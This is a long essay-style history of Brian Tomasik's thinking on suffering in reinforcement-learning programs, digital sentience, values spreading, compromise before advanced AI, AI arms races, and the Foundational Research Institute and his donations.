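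Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ. After an animal has learned that a cue precedes food, its dopamine spikes at the cue and not when it eats. This is much better evidence than the analogy with the news, because it comes from measurements of brains.

The parallel with dopamine is evidence about learning. Dopamine is not the same thing as pleasure, and neuroscientists distinguish between learning, wanting and liking, which do not all depend on the same parts of the brain. Tomasik accepted this and suggested that pleasure might correspond to the reward r instead of the prediction error. But in a simple program r is only a number that the program receives, and the parallel does not show that the program likes or dislikes it.

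Tomasik's argument also required programs to be at least slightly conscious. He argued that sentience comes in degrees and that even very simple agents trivially meet the main theories' criteria. For example, some theorists think consciousness requires awareness of one's own thoughts, and a program that logs its rewards and prints the log on request does something faintly similar. Tomasik did not claim that this amounts to much, and he said he would not call a program appreciably conscious for checking whether a variable named "mood" is set to "happy" or "sad" and then smiling or crying.

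His main argument that consciousness comes in degrees was evolutionary. If consciousness had switched on all at once, at some point two unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child. This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden switch among animals, but it does not show that every simple system has some consciousness, because consciousness could be absent below a certain level of complexity and increase gradually above it.

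### One laptop, one insect

Tomasik guessed, using a number he admitted he had made up, that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per learning update than one of these programs. But a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as a single insect. Because there are some ten billion billion insects and far fewer graduate students in AI, he concluded that insects were a vastly greater concern. He still thought so in 2017, when he estimated that there were billions of computers.

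Digital minds could therefore outweigh wild animals only in the future. A civilization that captured one per cent of the Sun's output would have about 4 × 10^24 watts, enough to run some 8 × 10^22 laptops at 50 watts each. If each laptop counted as one insect, together they would matter about 8,000 times as much as all the insects on Earth, even if computers never became more efficient. This assumes that a fly matters a thousand times more per update than a laptop. If it matters a billion times more, each laptop counts for a millionth of an insect, and all the laptops together would matter less than one per cent as much as Earth's insects. Nobody has evidence that rules out either figure.

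### Pleasure, pain and the minus sign

Even if a program has feelings, it is hard to tell whether they are good or bad. For example, a program might try to balance a pole for exactly 100 steps, receiving 0 at each step while the pole is up and −1 while it is down. It seems to receive only punishment. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, the program receives only positive numbers, but it makes exactly the same choices because its total rises by 200 whatever it does. Tomasik thought it absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness.

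He considered the idea that an experience is bad if the agent would prefer no experience. A program that could end its own run would try to do so if its rewards were negative and to continue if they were positive. But he pointed out that he would still feel pain as pain if he knew exactly when he would die, and that a simple program has no concept of death. He preferred to say that bad experiences are those an agent tries to get away from. This still does not settle the pole-balancing case, because the program could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

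This weakens one of his practical proposals. He borrowed the "Three Rs" of laboratory-animal welfare and suggested that researchers replace such programs with ones less like a feeling agent, reduce their number, and refine them, for instance by using rewards instead of punishments. One example was a computer-controlled fighter in a shooting game, whose designers gave it a penalty of 1 for being killed and 0.000002 for being wounded. But if adding a constant to every number changes nothing that matters, replacing penalties with rewards may not help the fighter. In the later essay on subroutines, he noted that this uncertainty gives people who put more weight on suffering than on happiness a reason to want fewer and less sentient subroutines, a reason classical utilitarians don't have.

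### Advice to animal advocates

Animal Charity Evaluators published Tomasik's guest post, "Why Digital Sentience is Relevant to Animal Activists", before an article on its December 2014 reviews. He wrote that machines would probably dominate in the long run, both on Earth and in space. Neurons carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second and fire at most 200 times a second, while electronic signals travel at 300 million metres a second and a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second. People can also copy digital agents without waiting for them to grow up. He argued that if most minds in the far future are digital, people who care about animals should ask how their work today will affect the treatment of those minds.

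He expected most people to grant rights to a perfect copy of a human brain, because it could describe its feelings. People also sympathize with robots that resemble pets, even ones far less intelligent than a fruit fly. He worried more about processes with no face or voice, which make up most computation today. He thought animal advocates could help, because they already campaign for creatures that few people see and that cannot speak for themselves. Persuading people to care about fish, crustaceans and possibly insects could prepare them to care about digital minds later.

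This also affects which charities look best. A charity for farm animals might help tens or hundreds of times as many animals per dollar as one for laboratory animals, but Tomasik doubted that their effects on the far future differ nearly as much. Campaigning for rats might do more to challenge prejudice, because people dislike rats more than cows. But leaflets about vegetarianism reach far more people than private lobbying of scientists does. He left the question open. He had no evidence that sympathy for rats carries over to software, and he acknowledged that technology, economics and politics had probably shaped history more than values.

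He did not ask advocates to ignore present suffering. He described a "spiritual" need to prevent some of it in the short run and thought it would feel "heartless" to focus only on a future that might never happen.

### Is computation enough?

Some philosophers think that experience depends on the electrochemical properties of living brains, in which case no program has experiences. Tomasik replied that this view explains nothing. He argued that a machine running the same algorithms as a human brain would be just as puzzled about its own consciousness as people are, and said he would care about a robot friend whatever it was made from. This is a good reply to someone who denies that a complete copy of a human mind could feel, but it is a much weaker argument that a program in a maze can feel, because that program has no thoughts about its own consciousness.

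Others accept that machines could suffer but set stricter conditions for it. In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked whether artificial thinking would have to involve suffering at all. By Tomasik's account, Metzinger named four conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, experience the suffering as its own, find it bad, and be unable to doubt it. Tomasik thought none of these was strictly necessary in the sense Metzinger meant. For example, a depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as their own, and someone who steps on a sharp object may be unsure for a moment whether the pain is real.

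The philosopher Steve Torrance rejected Tomasik's whole approach to consciousness, which holds that calling something conscious is like calling it a table, a matter of how well it fits a loose concept. Torrance had argued in 2000 that his own consciousness is an objective fact, so anyone who denied it would be wrong. Torrance (2014) expected the dispute between realists, who hold this view, and people who think consciousness depends on social relations to be crucial to how future generations organize their lives. Tomasik replied that a realist who is unsure whether programs are conscious should still give them a little weight.

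Brian's own view has a different problem. If people decide how far the concept reaches, someone who cares only about humans and some animals has not overlooked any fact. Alice raises this in the dialogue, and Brian concedes that she can limit her concern in this way. He can only ask why she cares about certain processes in brains and not about similar ones elsewhere.

### Small weights and large numbers

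The argument multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number only for people who think consciousness is all or nothing. For them, a one-in-a-million chance that maze programs are conscious means that very probably none are, however many programs people run. Tomasik believes that each program certainly matters a tiny amount, so his argument does not depend on a small chance that programs count.

Tomasik is adding up an enormous number of trivial harms, and anyone who agrees with Pearce that pinpricks never add up to agony can refuse to do that. In the later essay Tomasik answered that a dying video-game enemy fits the concept of unbearable suffering to an "astronomically weak degree", rather than having a mild pain, and so counts even for people who care only about the worst suffering. Pearce could reply that barely resembling agony is not the same as being a small amount of it.

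The reasoning also has no obvious place to stop. Two electrons repel each other as though they preferred to be further apart, and particles vastly outnumber programs. Tomasik accepted that anyone convinced by this kind of argument should probably worry far more about physics than about software. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy interviewed him for a study of which beings deserve moral concern. Its published notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), describe his view as a "brand of panpsychism", the belief that everything is to some extent conscious. In practice he did stop somewhere, writing in the essay on subroutines that simple software hardly moved him, that a system like AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, moved him more, and that insects moved him more still.

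It is also uncertain whether vast numbers of digital minds will ever exist. The argument that they will is "underdeveloped", according to *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, a later forum post. Another post, *Digital Minds*, raises the possibility that the designs that produce consciousness will have little commercial value and that conscious machines will remain curiosities. But if there are incentives to build conscious machines, their numbers could grow very quickly, because software is easy to copy. Some AI researchers have already tried to make systems more capable by giving them a global workspace, which supports Brian's guess that designers will find one useful. These doubts may favour working on animals now. *Why I'm focusing on invertebrate sentience* compares the two subjects and concludes that research on invertebrates is more promising for the time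 being.

### The risk of ridicule

People who thought concern for insects was crazy were unlikely to be more sympathetic to concern for subroutines, and their ridicule could spread to campaigns for farm animals. The worry persists in *We waited too long to take animal sentience seriously*, where the animal advocate Tobias Leenaert makes a case much like Tomasik's and warns that readers who care only about animals may find it "completely bonkers".

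Tomasik discussed the two subjects together. He lists a 2014 interview with the news site Vox about video-game characters, insects and sentience. In the paper, he wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone raising money for an organization called something like People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners. A group of that name had a website by 2015 and interviewed him.

Following his advice was nevertheless less risky than discussing his subject, because advocates could campaign for fish and rats without mentioning programs. In 2017 he thought it too early for any practical measures on behalf of machines beyond research and discussion. The Sentience Institute, which studies concern for animals and artificial minds, later took a similar position in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience*. It preferred to avoid mass outreach for now and approach researchers and advocates for other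 neglected groups, since these people are less likely to organize against the idea.

### Who else had written about it

In December 2012 Tomasik thought that work on artificial minds would have to start from nothing, but his 2014 paper cites a literature that goes back to the 1980s. In 1986 Michael LaChat asked whether creating a conscious AI would be acceptable, and compared it to medical experiments that do not benefit the patient. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, and later Peter Singer and Agata Sagan, suggested that sufficiently sophisticated robots would deserve rights. In 2008 Blay Whitby called for a debate on the abuse of robots, though he dismissed the idea that they were sentient. "The Machine Question", the proceedings of a 2012 world congress on AI and philosophy, included Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics*. Meghan Winsby's 2013 paper on whether people may build a computer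 that feels pain had "Suffering Subroutines" in its title, apparently by coincidence.

Most of these writers discussed advanced future machines or how people treat robots. Few had asked whether ordinary programs already mattered morally, and that question remained almost as neglected as Tomasik had supposed. On the broader question, he now had colleagues and arguments to build on, but one more writer would add less than he had expected in 2012.

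## Spreading values or shaping AI, 2013

In April 2013 Tomasik argued that changing what people value usually does more for the far future than preventing extinction. By December he was writing about how to keep governments from racing to build artificial general intelligence. He already believed in April that most future suffering would probably occur in computers, so the change was mainly in how he proposed to reduce it.

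### The case for spreading values

Values spreading means trying to improve the future by changing what people, and through them their successors, care about. Tomasik had recommended it for wild animals since 2009. In "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk" he compared it with the main alternative, reducing extinction risk. The reading list in EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* dates the essay to 6 April 2013, but the text now on Reducing Suffering is a later revision.

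Tomasik wrote it for people who want the future to contain as much happiness as possible. Their ideal is "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce happiness as efficiently as it can. He did not share this ideal, and explained in the Felicifia thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk* that he was not trying to promote utilitronium and cared more about preventing awful experiences. It would have been hard for him to make the comparison using his own values, because he was not sure that preventing extinction was good at all.

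People who want utilitronium often conclude that what matters most is for humanity to survive and colonize space. Tomasik replied that survival gives them what they want only if their descendants want it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, calls this kind of mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect it to do so. Most people think utilitronium would be pointless, but almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, and governments will spend billions to prevent it. Tomasik therefore expected one more person to make a larger difference by promoting utilitronium than by working to prevent extinction.

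Tomasik put this in a formula. Let P be the probability that humanity colonizes space, and suppose that U of the N people shaping the future want utilitronium. If they get a matching share of the future's resources, the expected value of the future to them is P × U/N. An organization that can raise either P by X per cent or U by Y per cent does better with the larger percentage, because P and U are multiplied together. Tomasik guessed that an organization spending millions of dollars would be lucky to manage an X of 0.1, while a Y of 1, 5 or 10 seemed plausible. With a Y of 5, spreading values would be 50 times better. The advantage disappears once an idea is popular. If 50 million of 500 million influential people already agreed, 50,000 converts would raise U by only 0.1 per cent.

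He also allowed for futures without utilitronium having some value, E, on a scale where a universe full of it counts as 1. This multiplies the value of extinction-risk work by 1 + E/(U/N). If there are 5,000 supporters among 500 million people and E is one ten-thousandth, the multiplier is 11, so a 5 per cent gain in supporters is only about four and a half times as valuable as the extinction-risk work. If E is one thousandth, roughly the most Tomasik thought likely, extinction-risk work is twice as valuable. He could still reply that 5 per cent of 5,000 is 250 people, and that a well-funded group ought to recruit many more.

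The larger problem, which Tomasik mentions in a footnote, is that U/N is the share of supporters in the far future, and this share might fall back after an advocate has raised it. If X is 0.1 and Y is 5, and ignoring E, the two kinds of work are equally good if 2 per cent of the gain lasts. It is unclear whether even that much would last, because nobody has measured how much of a change in attitudes survives for several centuries. Arepo suggested on the forum that some habits spread by themselves because each person who adopts them passes them on to more than one other person, as may have happened with holding doors open. Tomasik answered that people already like it when others hold doors, and that utilitronium has no such appeal.

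Some readers thought that people would find the right values anyway as they became more rational. Tomasik agreed that competition pushes organisms towards accurate beliefs, since they all have to survive in the same physical world, but he saw no similar pressure towards his values. If nobody promoted them, he expected that only a tiny minority would continue to hold them or that they would disappear.

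### How AI could fix values in place

Tomasik thought it very likely that random change or competition would eventually erase any values he managed to spread. But he thought that within a few centuries people might create a singleton, the single controlling power Bostrom had described, with mechanisms to stop its goals from changing. Its values could then last indefinitely, which effective altruists call value lock-in. Regions of space might also keep their own values without a singleton, if distance protected them from conquest and each had a reliable way to preserve them.

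Suppose that half of any change in attitudes disappears every 25 years. If an AI locks in society's values after 50 years, a quarter of the change remains and lasts as long as the AI does. If this happens after 200 years, less than half a per cent remains, and if it never happens, the change dwindles to nothing. Influence is therefore worth most shortly before values are locked in, and worth more with the people who build the AI than with the general public, whose opinions reach the AI only indirectly. Tomasik made the general point in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay first written in October 2013 and revised until 2015. He expected AI to control the future unless a catastrophe came first, so other work would ultimately matter through its influence on AI.

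Lock-in could fail in several ways. A singleton's goals might be pointless or unstable, and Tomasik adds two other difficulties in the current text of his essay on space colonization. The first is that the singleton's designers might care only about their own gain. The second, pointed out by Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, is that a singleton on Earth might fear competition from aliens and hurry to build more powerful successors. If it could not verify that they shared its goals, those goals would drift.

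If competition or drift always prevails, neither advocates nor people who try to shape an AI's goals will have long-run influence. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer one approach over the other, but it does favour helping animals alive today, because that help matters even if its effects don't last.

Tomasik was also unsure whether he wanted humanity's goals locked in. People who hope for a happy future have reason to want those goals to last, but he did not know whether a future under human values would contain less suffering than one under alien values. This became a central question for the Foundational Research Institute.

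### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, published a reply, *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano 2013), on his blog, Rational Altruist, on 13 June. He discussed attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, in the hope that the change would last and affect how society uses its resources. He thought it "far-fetched" that this would work, but his main objection was that it would not be particularly desirable even if it did.

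Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's arguments. He later added a note at the top of his own essay saying he now disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose ten groups of equal size want ten different things from the far future. Each can work on a shared problem, which improves every group's prospects by 1 unit, or recruit, which gains the group 5 units at the expense of the other nine. Any one group does better by recruiting. But if all ten recruit, the gains and losses cancel out, whereas if all ten work on the shared problem, each gains 10 units.

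The essay already addressed part of this objection. Tomasik wrote that one altruist's choice has little effect on what others choose. Even if nine friends with other goals followed him out of extinction-risk work, the loss would be ten times his own, but values spreading might be 10 or 100 times as effective. This comparison counts the work his friends would stop doing but leaves out the work they would start, which is recruiting for goals that compete with his.

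He still saw a place for persuasion, and wrote in the note that people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about. He objected only to promoting one's own values in a way that wastes resources others could share. He judged a method by how the listener sees it. A campaigner against the death penalty who offers evidence and clear reasoning does an open-minded person a service, even if that person changes sides, but one who uses ominous music and deceptive pictures takes something from people who would not have chosen to be changed. In the same way, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and most people would understand why.

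By this standard, much of Tomasik's work for wild animals was unobjectionable, since his essays consisted mostly of arguments and nobody had to read them. But some people do not want their minds changed by any method. Tomasik imagined a farmer who supports slavery and wants to keep supporting it, and he conceded that even purely intellectual persuasion technically harms this man. He answered that any bargain weighted by power would give the man's side almost nothing, so the man might do better to accept a couple of shirts in exchange for listening.

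How much Christiano's objection matters depends partly on whether people would agree after enough thought. If they would, advocacy may only speed up a change that would happen anyway; otherwise, it shifts influence from one group to another. A comment in the EA Forum discussion *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* cites Christiano's post and his exchange with Tomasik below it for arguments on both sides. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have since returned to the question in *Convergence and Compromise*, asking how far people will converge on the right values and how far trade between groups that do not converge can lead to a good future. They think a nearly best future is very unlikely unless people work hard for it.

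Advocacy can also be useful even if the values it spreads do not last for centuries. Tobias Baumann pointed out in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) that it may inspire more people to work on the problems the advocate cares about. A leaflet about insects, for example, could lead a reader to become a researcher.

### Bargaining with people who want other things

Carl Shulman had also been urging Tomasik to cooperate with people whose values differed from his. Tomasik acknowledged that he had resisted at first but eventually realized Shulman was right, as had often happened between them on questions of fact and strategy.

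Tomasik's reasons were mostly practical. He expected that those who develop AI and spaceflight despite their critics would end up with most of the world's power, and that they would tend to be the people who most want to colonize space. Critics who fought them would probably lose and might be remembered as fanatics. He noted that the Unabomber's crimes have damaged the reputation of other opponents of technology. An alliance with them would give people who worry about suffering a say in smaller decisions, such as whether to send wildlife to other planets. He also thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that colonization would reduce suffering on balance, in which case a successful campaign against it would have done harm.

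*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) turned this into a general argument. Tomasik first wrote the essay on 26 July, six weeks after Christiano's post, and last revised it in 2018. In his main example, deep ecologists who want to keep every ecosystem as it is compete with animal welfarists who want to remove most wild habitat. Whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence wins everything. The two sides are equally strong, and each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each has an expected value of 50.

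They can do better by making a deal. If the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites, the welfarists could remove the 60 per cent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least. They could also replace some animals with lifelike robots that do not suffer when eaten. Each side might then get about 60 with certainty. The deal works because the two sides' goals are not exactly opposed.

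Suffering reducers, as Tomasik calls people with his priorities, are much weaker than either side in this example. Suppose, for illustration, that colonization will produce 100 units of suffering if its supporters do as they like. Suffering reducers could fight for full control, with one chance in a thousand of winning and preventing all of it, for an expected reduction of 0.1 units. Or they could ask for a concession that would prevent 10 units, such as using painless algorithms wherever these are only slightly less efficient. If there is one chance in five that the supporters agree and keep their word, the expected reduction is 2 units, or 20 times as much. The concession remains the better choice as long as that chance is above one in a hundred.

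Supporters of colonization also need a reason to agree. Ending the fight removes their one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it, so if they want nothing else from the deal, they should give up at most about a thousandth of what they hope to gain. Suffering reducers must therefore look for changes that prevent a great deal of suffering but require supporters to give up almost nothing. Such changes may exist if most future suffering is a by-product of computations that people want for other reasons, but nobody knows how many more resources the painless versions would need.

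The limit is less strict if the supporters already care a little about suffering, as Tomasik thought nearly everyone does. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* presents a related argument about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care too little to pay for such a goal alone, but all of them can benefit if they agree to pay together. Forethought tentatively concludes that spreading power widely would be good, because more people could then gain from such agreements.

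Tomasik credited Shulman with another point, that risk aversion makes people more willing to bargain. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself gains little from owning a galaxy, so she should happily exchange a tiny chance of controlling everything for a near certainty of that copy. An agent would prefer to fight if it thought the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, because half the available matter M would be worth M²/4 to it, while an even chance of all the matter would be worth M²/2. Tomasik thought agents like this were rare. People who hold certain values sacred become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money, although they may give up one sacred value for another.

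A bargain also depends on how strong each side is, and Tomasik thought this was unavoidable. Because he expected the movement for wild animals to grow, he did not want it to settle early for small concessions. He compared it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. By his reasoning, every group has a motive to recruit before it bargains, so compromise does not entirely end the contest that Christiano's objection was about.

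Groups could agree to stop recruiting against each other. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should give the part of their spending that cancels out to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that did this. He thought each side might be too confident of its own effectiveness to accept equal terms. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, a companion essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, he suggested bringing together people with different moral views so that they learn to sympathize with one another. He wondered whether the result would be a compromise or a new morality that blended the old ones.

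He also tried to estimate how much suffering such work might prevent, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*. He asked readers not to compare the result with ordinary cost-effectiveness figures, because his inputs were "so noisy and arbitrary". He did not claim that promoting cooperation was obviously better than other approaches, and the estimate is not evidence that it is.

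### Why the bargain has to come before AI

Any such deal needs enforcement. Courts and contracts provide it in peaceful societies, and people who expect to meet again have reason to keep their promises. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the successful computer programs cooperated first and retaliated only when another player cheated. Tomasik advised suffering reducers to do the same. But a race to build the first artificial general intelligence might have only one round, since the winner could take everything and would not have to worry about retaliation.

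Bargaining would be even harder after colonization. The Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light-years across, so delegates from its edges would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre and as long again to send home the result. That would allow roughly 10,000 meetings in a trillion years, but nobody could easily check whether a distant galaxy was keeping the agreement. Tomasik concluded that it would be easiest to divide up the future before the first probes leave. He doubted that even an agreement reached then would hold, because the goals of learning machines might change over billions of years.

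This is the main reason AI replaced advocacy in his plans. If anything ever fixes values for a very long time, it will probably be an AI, and people with different values have to reach an agreement before someone builds it. Slower and less hostile development of AI would give them the time they need to do so. Many groups can work for that together, whereas recruiting sets them against one another.

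Persuasion was still useful, since a larger movement can bargain for more. But in his writing from the second half of 2013, Tomasik treated AI strategy as a competing priority. AI strategy is the study of how decisions about developing advanced AI affect long-run outcomes, and which of those decisions to try to influence.

### Which developments to speed up

In *Differential Intellectual Progress*, Tomasik asked which kinds of knowledge people should want sooner and which later. He took the idea from Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They wanted work on AI safety to advance faster than work on making AI more capable. They wrote about reducing risk, and Tomasik said he would replace "risk" with "suffering".

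| Development | Speed it up? | Tomasik's reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research on AI | Yes | Perhaps among the most effective ways to make AI developers more careful |
| Social science | Yes | Helps people build institutions for cooperation |
| Education that combines philosophy and science | Yes | Produces people who understand technology and think about its purpose |
| Education in general | Unclear | Speeds up technology as well as wisdom |
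| Economic growth | Unclear | May make societies more peaceful, but brings powerful technology sooner |
| Computer hardware | Probably not | Leaves less time to prepare and lets more groups build AI |
| Artificial consciousness | Probably not | Society should become more humane first |

The row on hardware relies on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Tomasik must have added that argument after the book came out in 2014. Bostrom also worried that if hardware gets far ahead of software, the first successful program could become powerful suddenly. On artificial consciousness, Tomasik imagined violent video games that advertise conscious enemies. The programmer Steve Grand had defended his attempts to build simple conscious creatures by saying they make people think about what consciousness is. Tomasik answered that there was already enough technical work to keep philosophers busy.

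Tomasik was least certain about economic growth. He argued that if people in the Middle Ages had developed technology fast enough to build AI, they would have done so with worse institutions and less understanding than people have now. But growth also makes societies wiser, so the question is whether a given increase in wealth brings more wisdom when it happens slowly or quickly. Shulman pointed out that AI may not progress at the same speed as the economy. If a slump caused a war, governments might spend heavily on military research, and AI would arrive sooner in a poorer and more hostile world. Tomasik also quoted a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, who observed that research is such a small part of the economy that a cold war could affect it more than growth would.

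Much of this resembles the advice in graduation speeches, as Tomasik admitted, and economic and military competition may leave little room for it. He replied that writers and the founders of religions had changed history in ways that were not inevitable. But he warned that slowing down to think might make things worse if the people chasing fast breakthroughs were the only ones who didn't, because caution would then be less likely to prevail.

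Tomasik's title calls such progress a "positive-sum project", one that leaves everybody better off, but he noticed that this is not always true for someone with his values. Suppose ten people want to build shelters so that humanity can recover from a disaster, and one person opposes them. If the effort put into shelters is proportional to the difference between the two sides, nine units go into shelters. If education multiplies both sides by 100, the figures become 1,000 and 100, and 900 units go into shelters. Everyone has more resources, but the opponent is worse off. Tomasik was probably such an opponent, because shelters make colonization more likely without making it more humane. The example suggests that general wisdom helps suffering reducers mainly where the majority does not oppose their goals.

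### Why an arms race would be bad for suffering reducers

Tomasik thought most people, including suffering reducers, lose from an AI arms race. On 5 December 2013 he published the essay that became the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), last revised in 2016. He saw a decent chance that governments would build artificial general intelligence first, because he doubted the militaries of powerful countries would leave this research in private hands indefinitely. If these countries were hostile to one another, their developers might take more risks, have more aggressive aims and make more mistakes.

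Two equally matched teams might each rush to build AI even though both would regret it. Suppose each team values winning with a carefully built AI at 100 and winning with a rushed one at 60, and a team that rushes while the other is careful wins nine times out of ten.

| Choice | Value to team A | Value to team B | Chance that the winning AI has safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 100% |
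| A rushes, B is careful | 54 | 10 | 10% |
| Both rush | 30 | 30 | 0% |

Team A gains by rushing if B is careful, but then B has to rush too, and each team ends up with 30 instead of 50. Suffering reducers have no team of their own, so their prospects depend almost entirely on the last column. A team with time to spare may listen to requests for safeguards against sentient simulations and suffering subroutines, as well as safeguards for its own purposes. Tomasik thought a team in a hurry was less likely to include them.

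The example assumes that a careful AI is better for suffering reducers. That may be false if care mainly makes the AI obey people who then fill the galaxy with minds, some of whom suffer. But someone unsure about that can still prefer a world in which the developers have time to negotiate.

If Tomasik was right, a charity's effect on international relations could matter more than its stated purpose. He suggested that a charity's flow-through effects, the indirect, long-run consequences of work with a nearer aim, should include any change in countries' willingness to cooperate. He thought that if only the United States slowed down, China might lead, and that this could be slightly worse because China then showed less concern for animals and had a more authoritarian government. But he expected that difference to matter much less than how fast the whole world moved. The United States tended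 to set the pace in military technology, so he thought slower American progress would probably reduce the pressure on other countries.

Telling governments that AI may decide the world's future could persuade them either to cooperate or to start racing, so he advised against popularizing the idea too openly. He nevertheless posted a version of the essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, on LessWrong, where many readers were already worried about AI.

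## A research institute for future suffering and its view of AI safety, 2013–2015

In December 2012 Tomasik guessed that he would need five to seven years before he could help start an organization for artificial minds. But in 2013 he left Microsoft and, with friends in Switzerland, founded a broader organization, the Foundational Research Institute, to study how to reduce suffering in the long run. He wanted to spend several years on that question before running any campaigns, because he was unsure whether many of the usual approaches reduced suffering or increased it.

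Tomasik continued his animal work. According to the EA Forum's article *Brian Tomasik*, he sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators from 2012 to 2015. He also gave small sums to Animal Ethics, which he hoped would persuade ecologists and students to take up Ng's welfare biology. But from 2014 he put most of his resources into his own research.

### Where the money went

Tomasik gave money to an AI organization before he gave any to a group for wild animals. In July 2009, the month he published "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering", he asked the Felicifia forum where he should donate at least $15,000 a year. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals but knew of no organization that did so (Tomasik 2009, *Charities*). He offered seed money to anyone who would start one. He was also considering Vegan Outreach, campaigns for less painful slaughter, and the Singularity Institute,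 now MIRI.

He roughly estimated the value of a law to make chicken slaughter less painful. American humane slaughter law did not cover birds, and the country killed about nine billion chickens a year, or roughly 200 billion over the following two decades. A law that made their deaths a quarter less painful would do as much good as preventing 50 billion slaughters. If $10 million raised the chance of passing it by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters. His highest estimate for Vegan Outreach was 358 per dollar, although its leaflets also spared animals life on a farm.

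He chose neither, and by 15 August he had committed himself to the Singularity Institute, for a research project he had arranged with suffering in mind. Arepo, who had also questioned the proposed lobby group for wild animals, thought this a poor choice. He argued that errors in guessed numbers add up quickly, and that Vegan Outreach was "virtually transparent" compared with the Singularity Institute. Tomasik also had doubts, because he feared that even a friendly AI might fill the universe with wild animals if its designers valued nature or gave little thought to animal suffering.

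By 2010 those doubts had grown. He worried that preventing extinction might do harm, and he was not sure that a friendly AI would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer. He went back to animal charities for the rest of his time at Microsoft.

| Year | Recipient | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Singularity Institute | Research that it would not otherwise have done, with more focus on suffering |
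| 2010–2011 | Vegan Outreach | Spreads the idea that animal suffering matters |
| 2012 | Vegan Outreach, for advertisements | The Humane League had promising results from similar ones |
| 2013 | Animal Charity Evaluators | Each dollar might improve how other people give |

He gave $12,000 a year because Microsoft matched donations up to that amount. With the match, this came to $120,000 over five years, four-fifths of which went to animal groups. His donations therefore moved away from AI after 2009, even as he came to think it more likely that most suffering would involve AI. When he turned to AI strategy in 2013, he contributed his working time.

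In 2014 he was recommending MIRI to other donors again, after changing his mind about it several times. He thought its work could benefit people with many different values. He was less sure about the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, because it also worked on other extinction risks. He thought encouraging people to prepare for recovery after a disaster could be quite harmful, since a civilization that recovers can still colonize space.

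### The Swiss colleagues

Adriano Mannino, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus belonged to the Swiss group that became the Effective Altruism Foundation. The group also worked for animals, and one of its projects, Sentience Politics, campaigned for more plant-based food in public canteens.

In December 2015 the three published a discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of AI with Thomas Metzinger and two other co-authors. They wrote it for policymakers and covered both job losses from automation and machines more intelligent than people. They recommended more research on AI safety and more international cooperation. They also discussed artificial consciousness and the possibility that machines will suffer. Apart from this last concern, people with ordinary values could accept almost all of the paper, which fits the strategy of compromise that Tomasik had proposed in 2013.

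Slightly later, the institute published its reasons for prioritizing AI in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The paper's argument relies on value lock-in, since an AI more intelligent than people would plausibly be better at surviving and at keeping its goals.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* explains why wild animals ranked lower. The foundation thought it very plausible that they experience most of the suffering in the world today. But it thought there were plausible s-risks, its term for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, that were even larger and that people had a significant chance of affecting. It thought the best case for funding work on wild animals was the belief that all attempts to influence the long-term future will fail.

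Someone could accept this reasoning without changing their values, because it depends on how much suffering the future may contain and whether anyone can reduce it. These are an organization's positions from 2016 and 2018, so they are only weak evidence of what persuaded Mannino, Gloor or Althaus earlier.

### Scoring the charities

In 2014 Tomasik used words rather than scores to describe the charities he had supported. He called MIRI's effect "very positive with high variance" and thought groups that preserve the environment often did harm. *My Donation Recommendations*, a later version of the same page, scores the charities by how much suffering he expected them to prevent. He mentions lowering MIRI's score in 2018, so the current table dates from that year or later.

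He gave each score an error range, which he said might be something like a 75 per cent confidence interval but was not meant to be precise. If the range is a 75 per cent interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, each score and its range imply a probability that the charity does more good than harm.

| Charity | Expected score | Range | Implied chance of doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational Research Institute | 200 | −200 to 600 | 72% |
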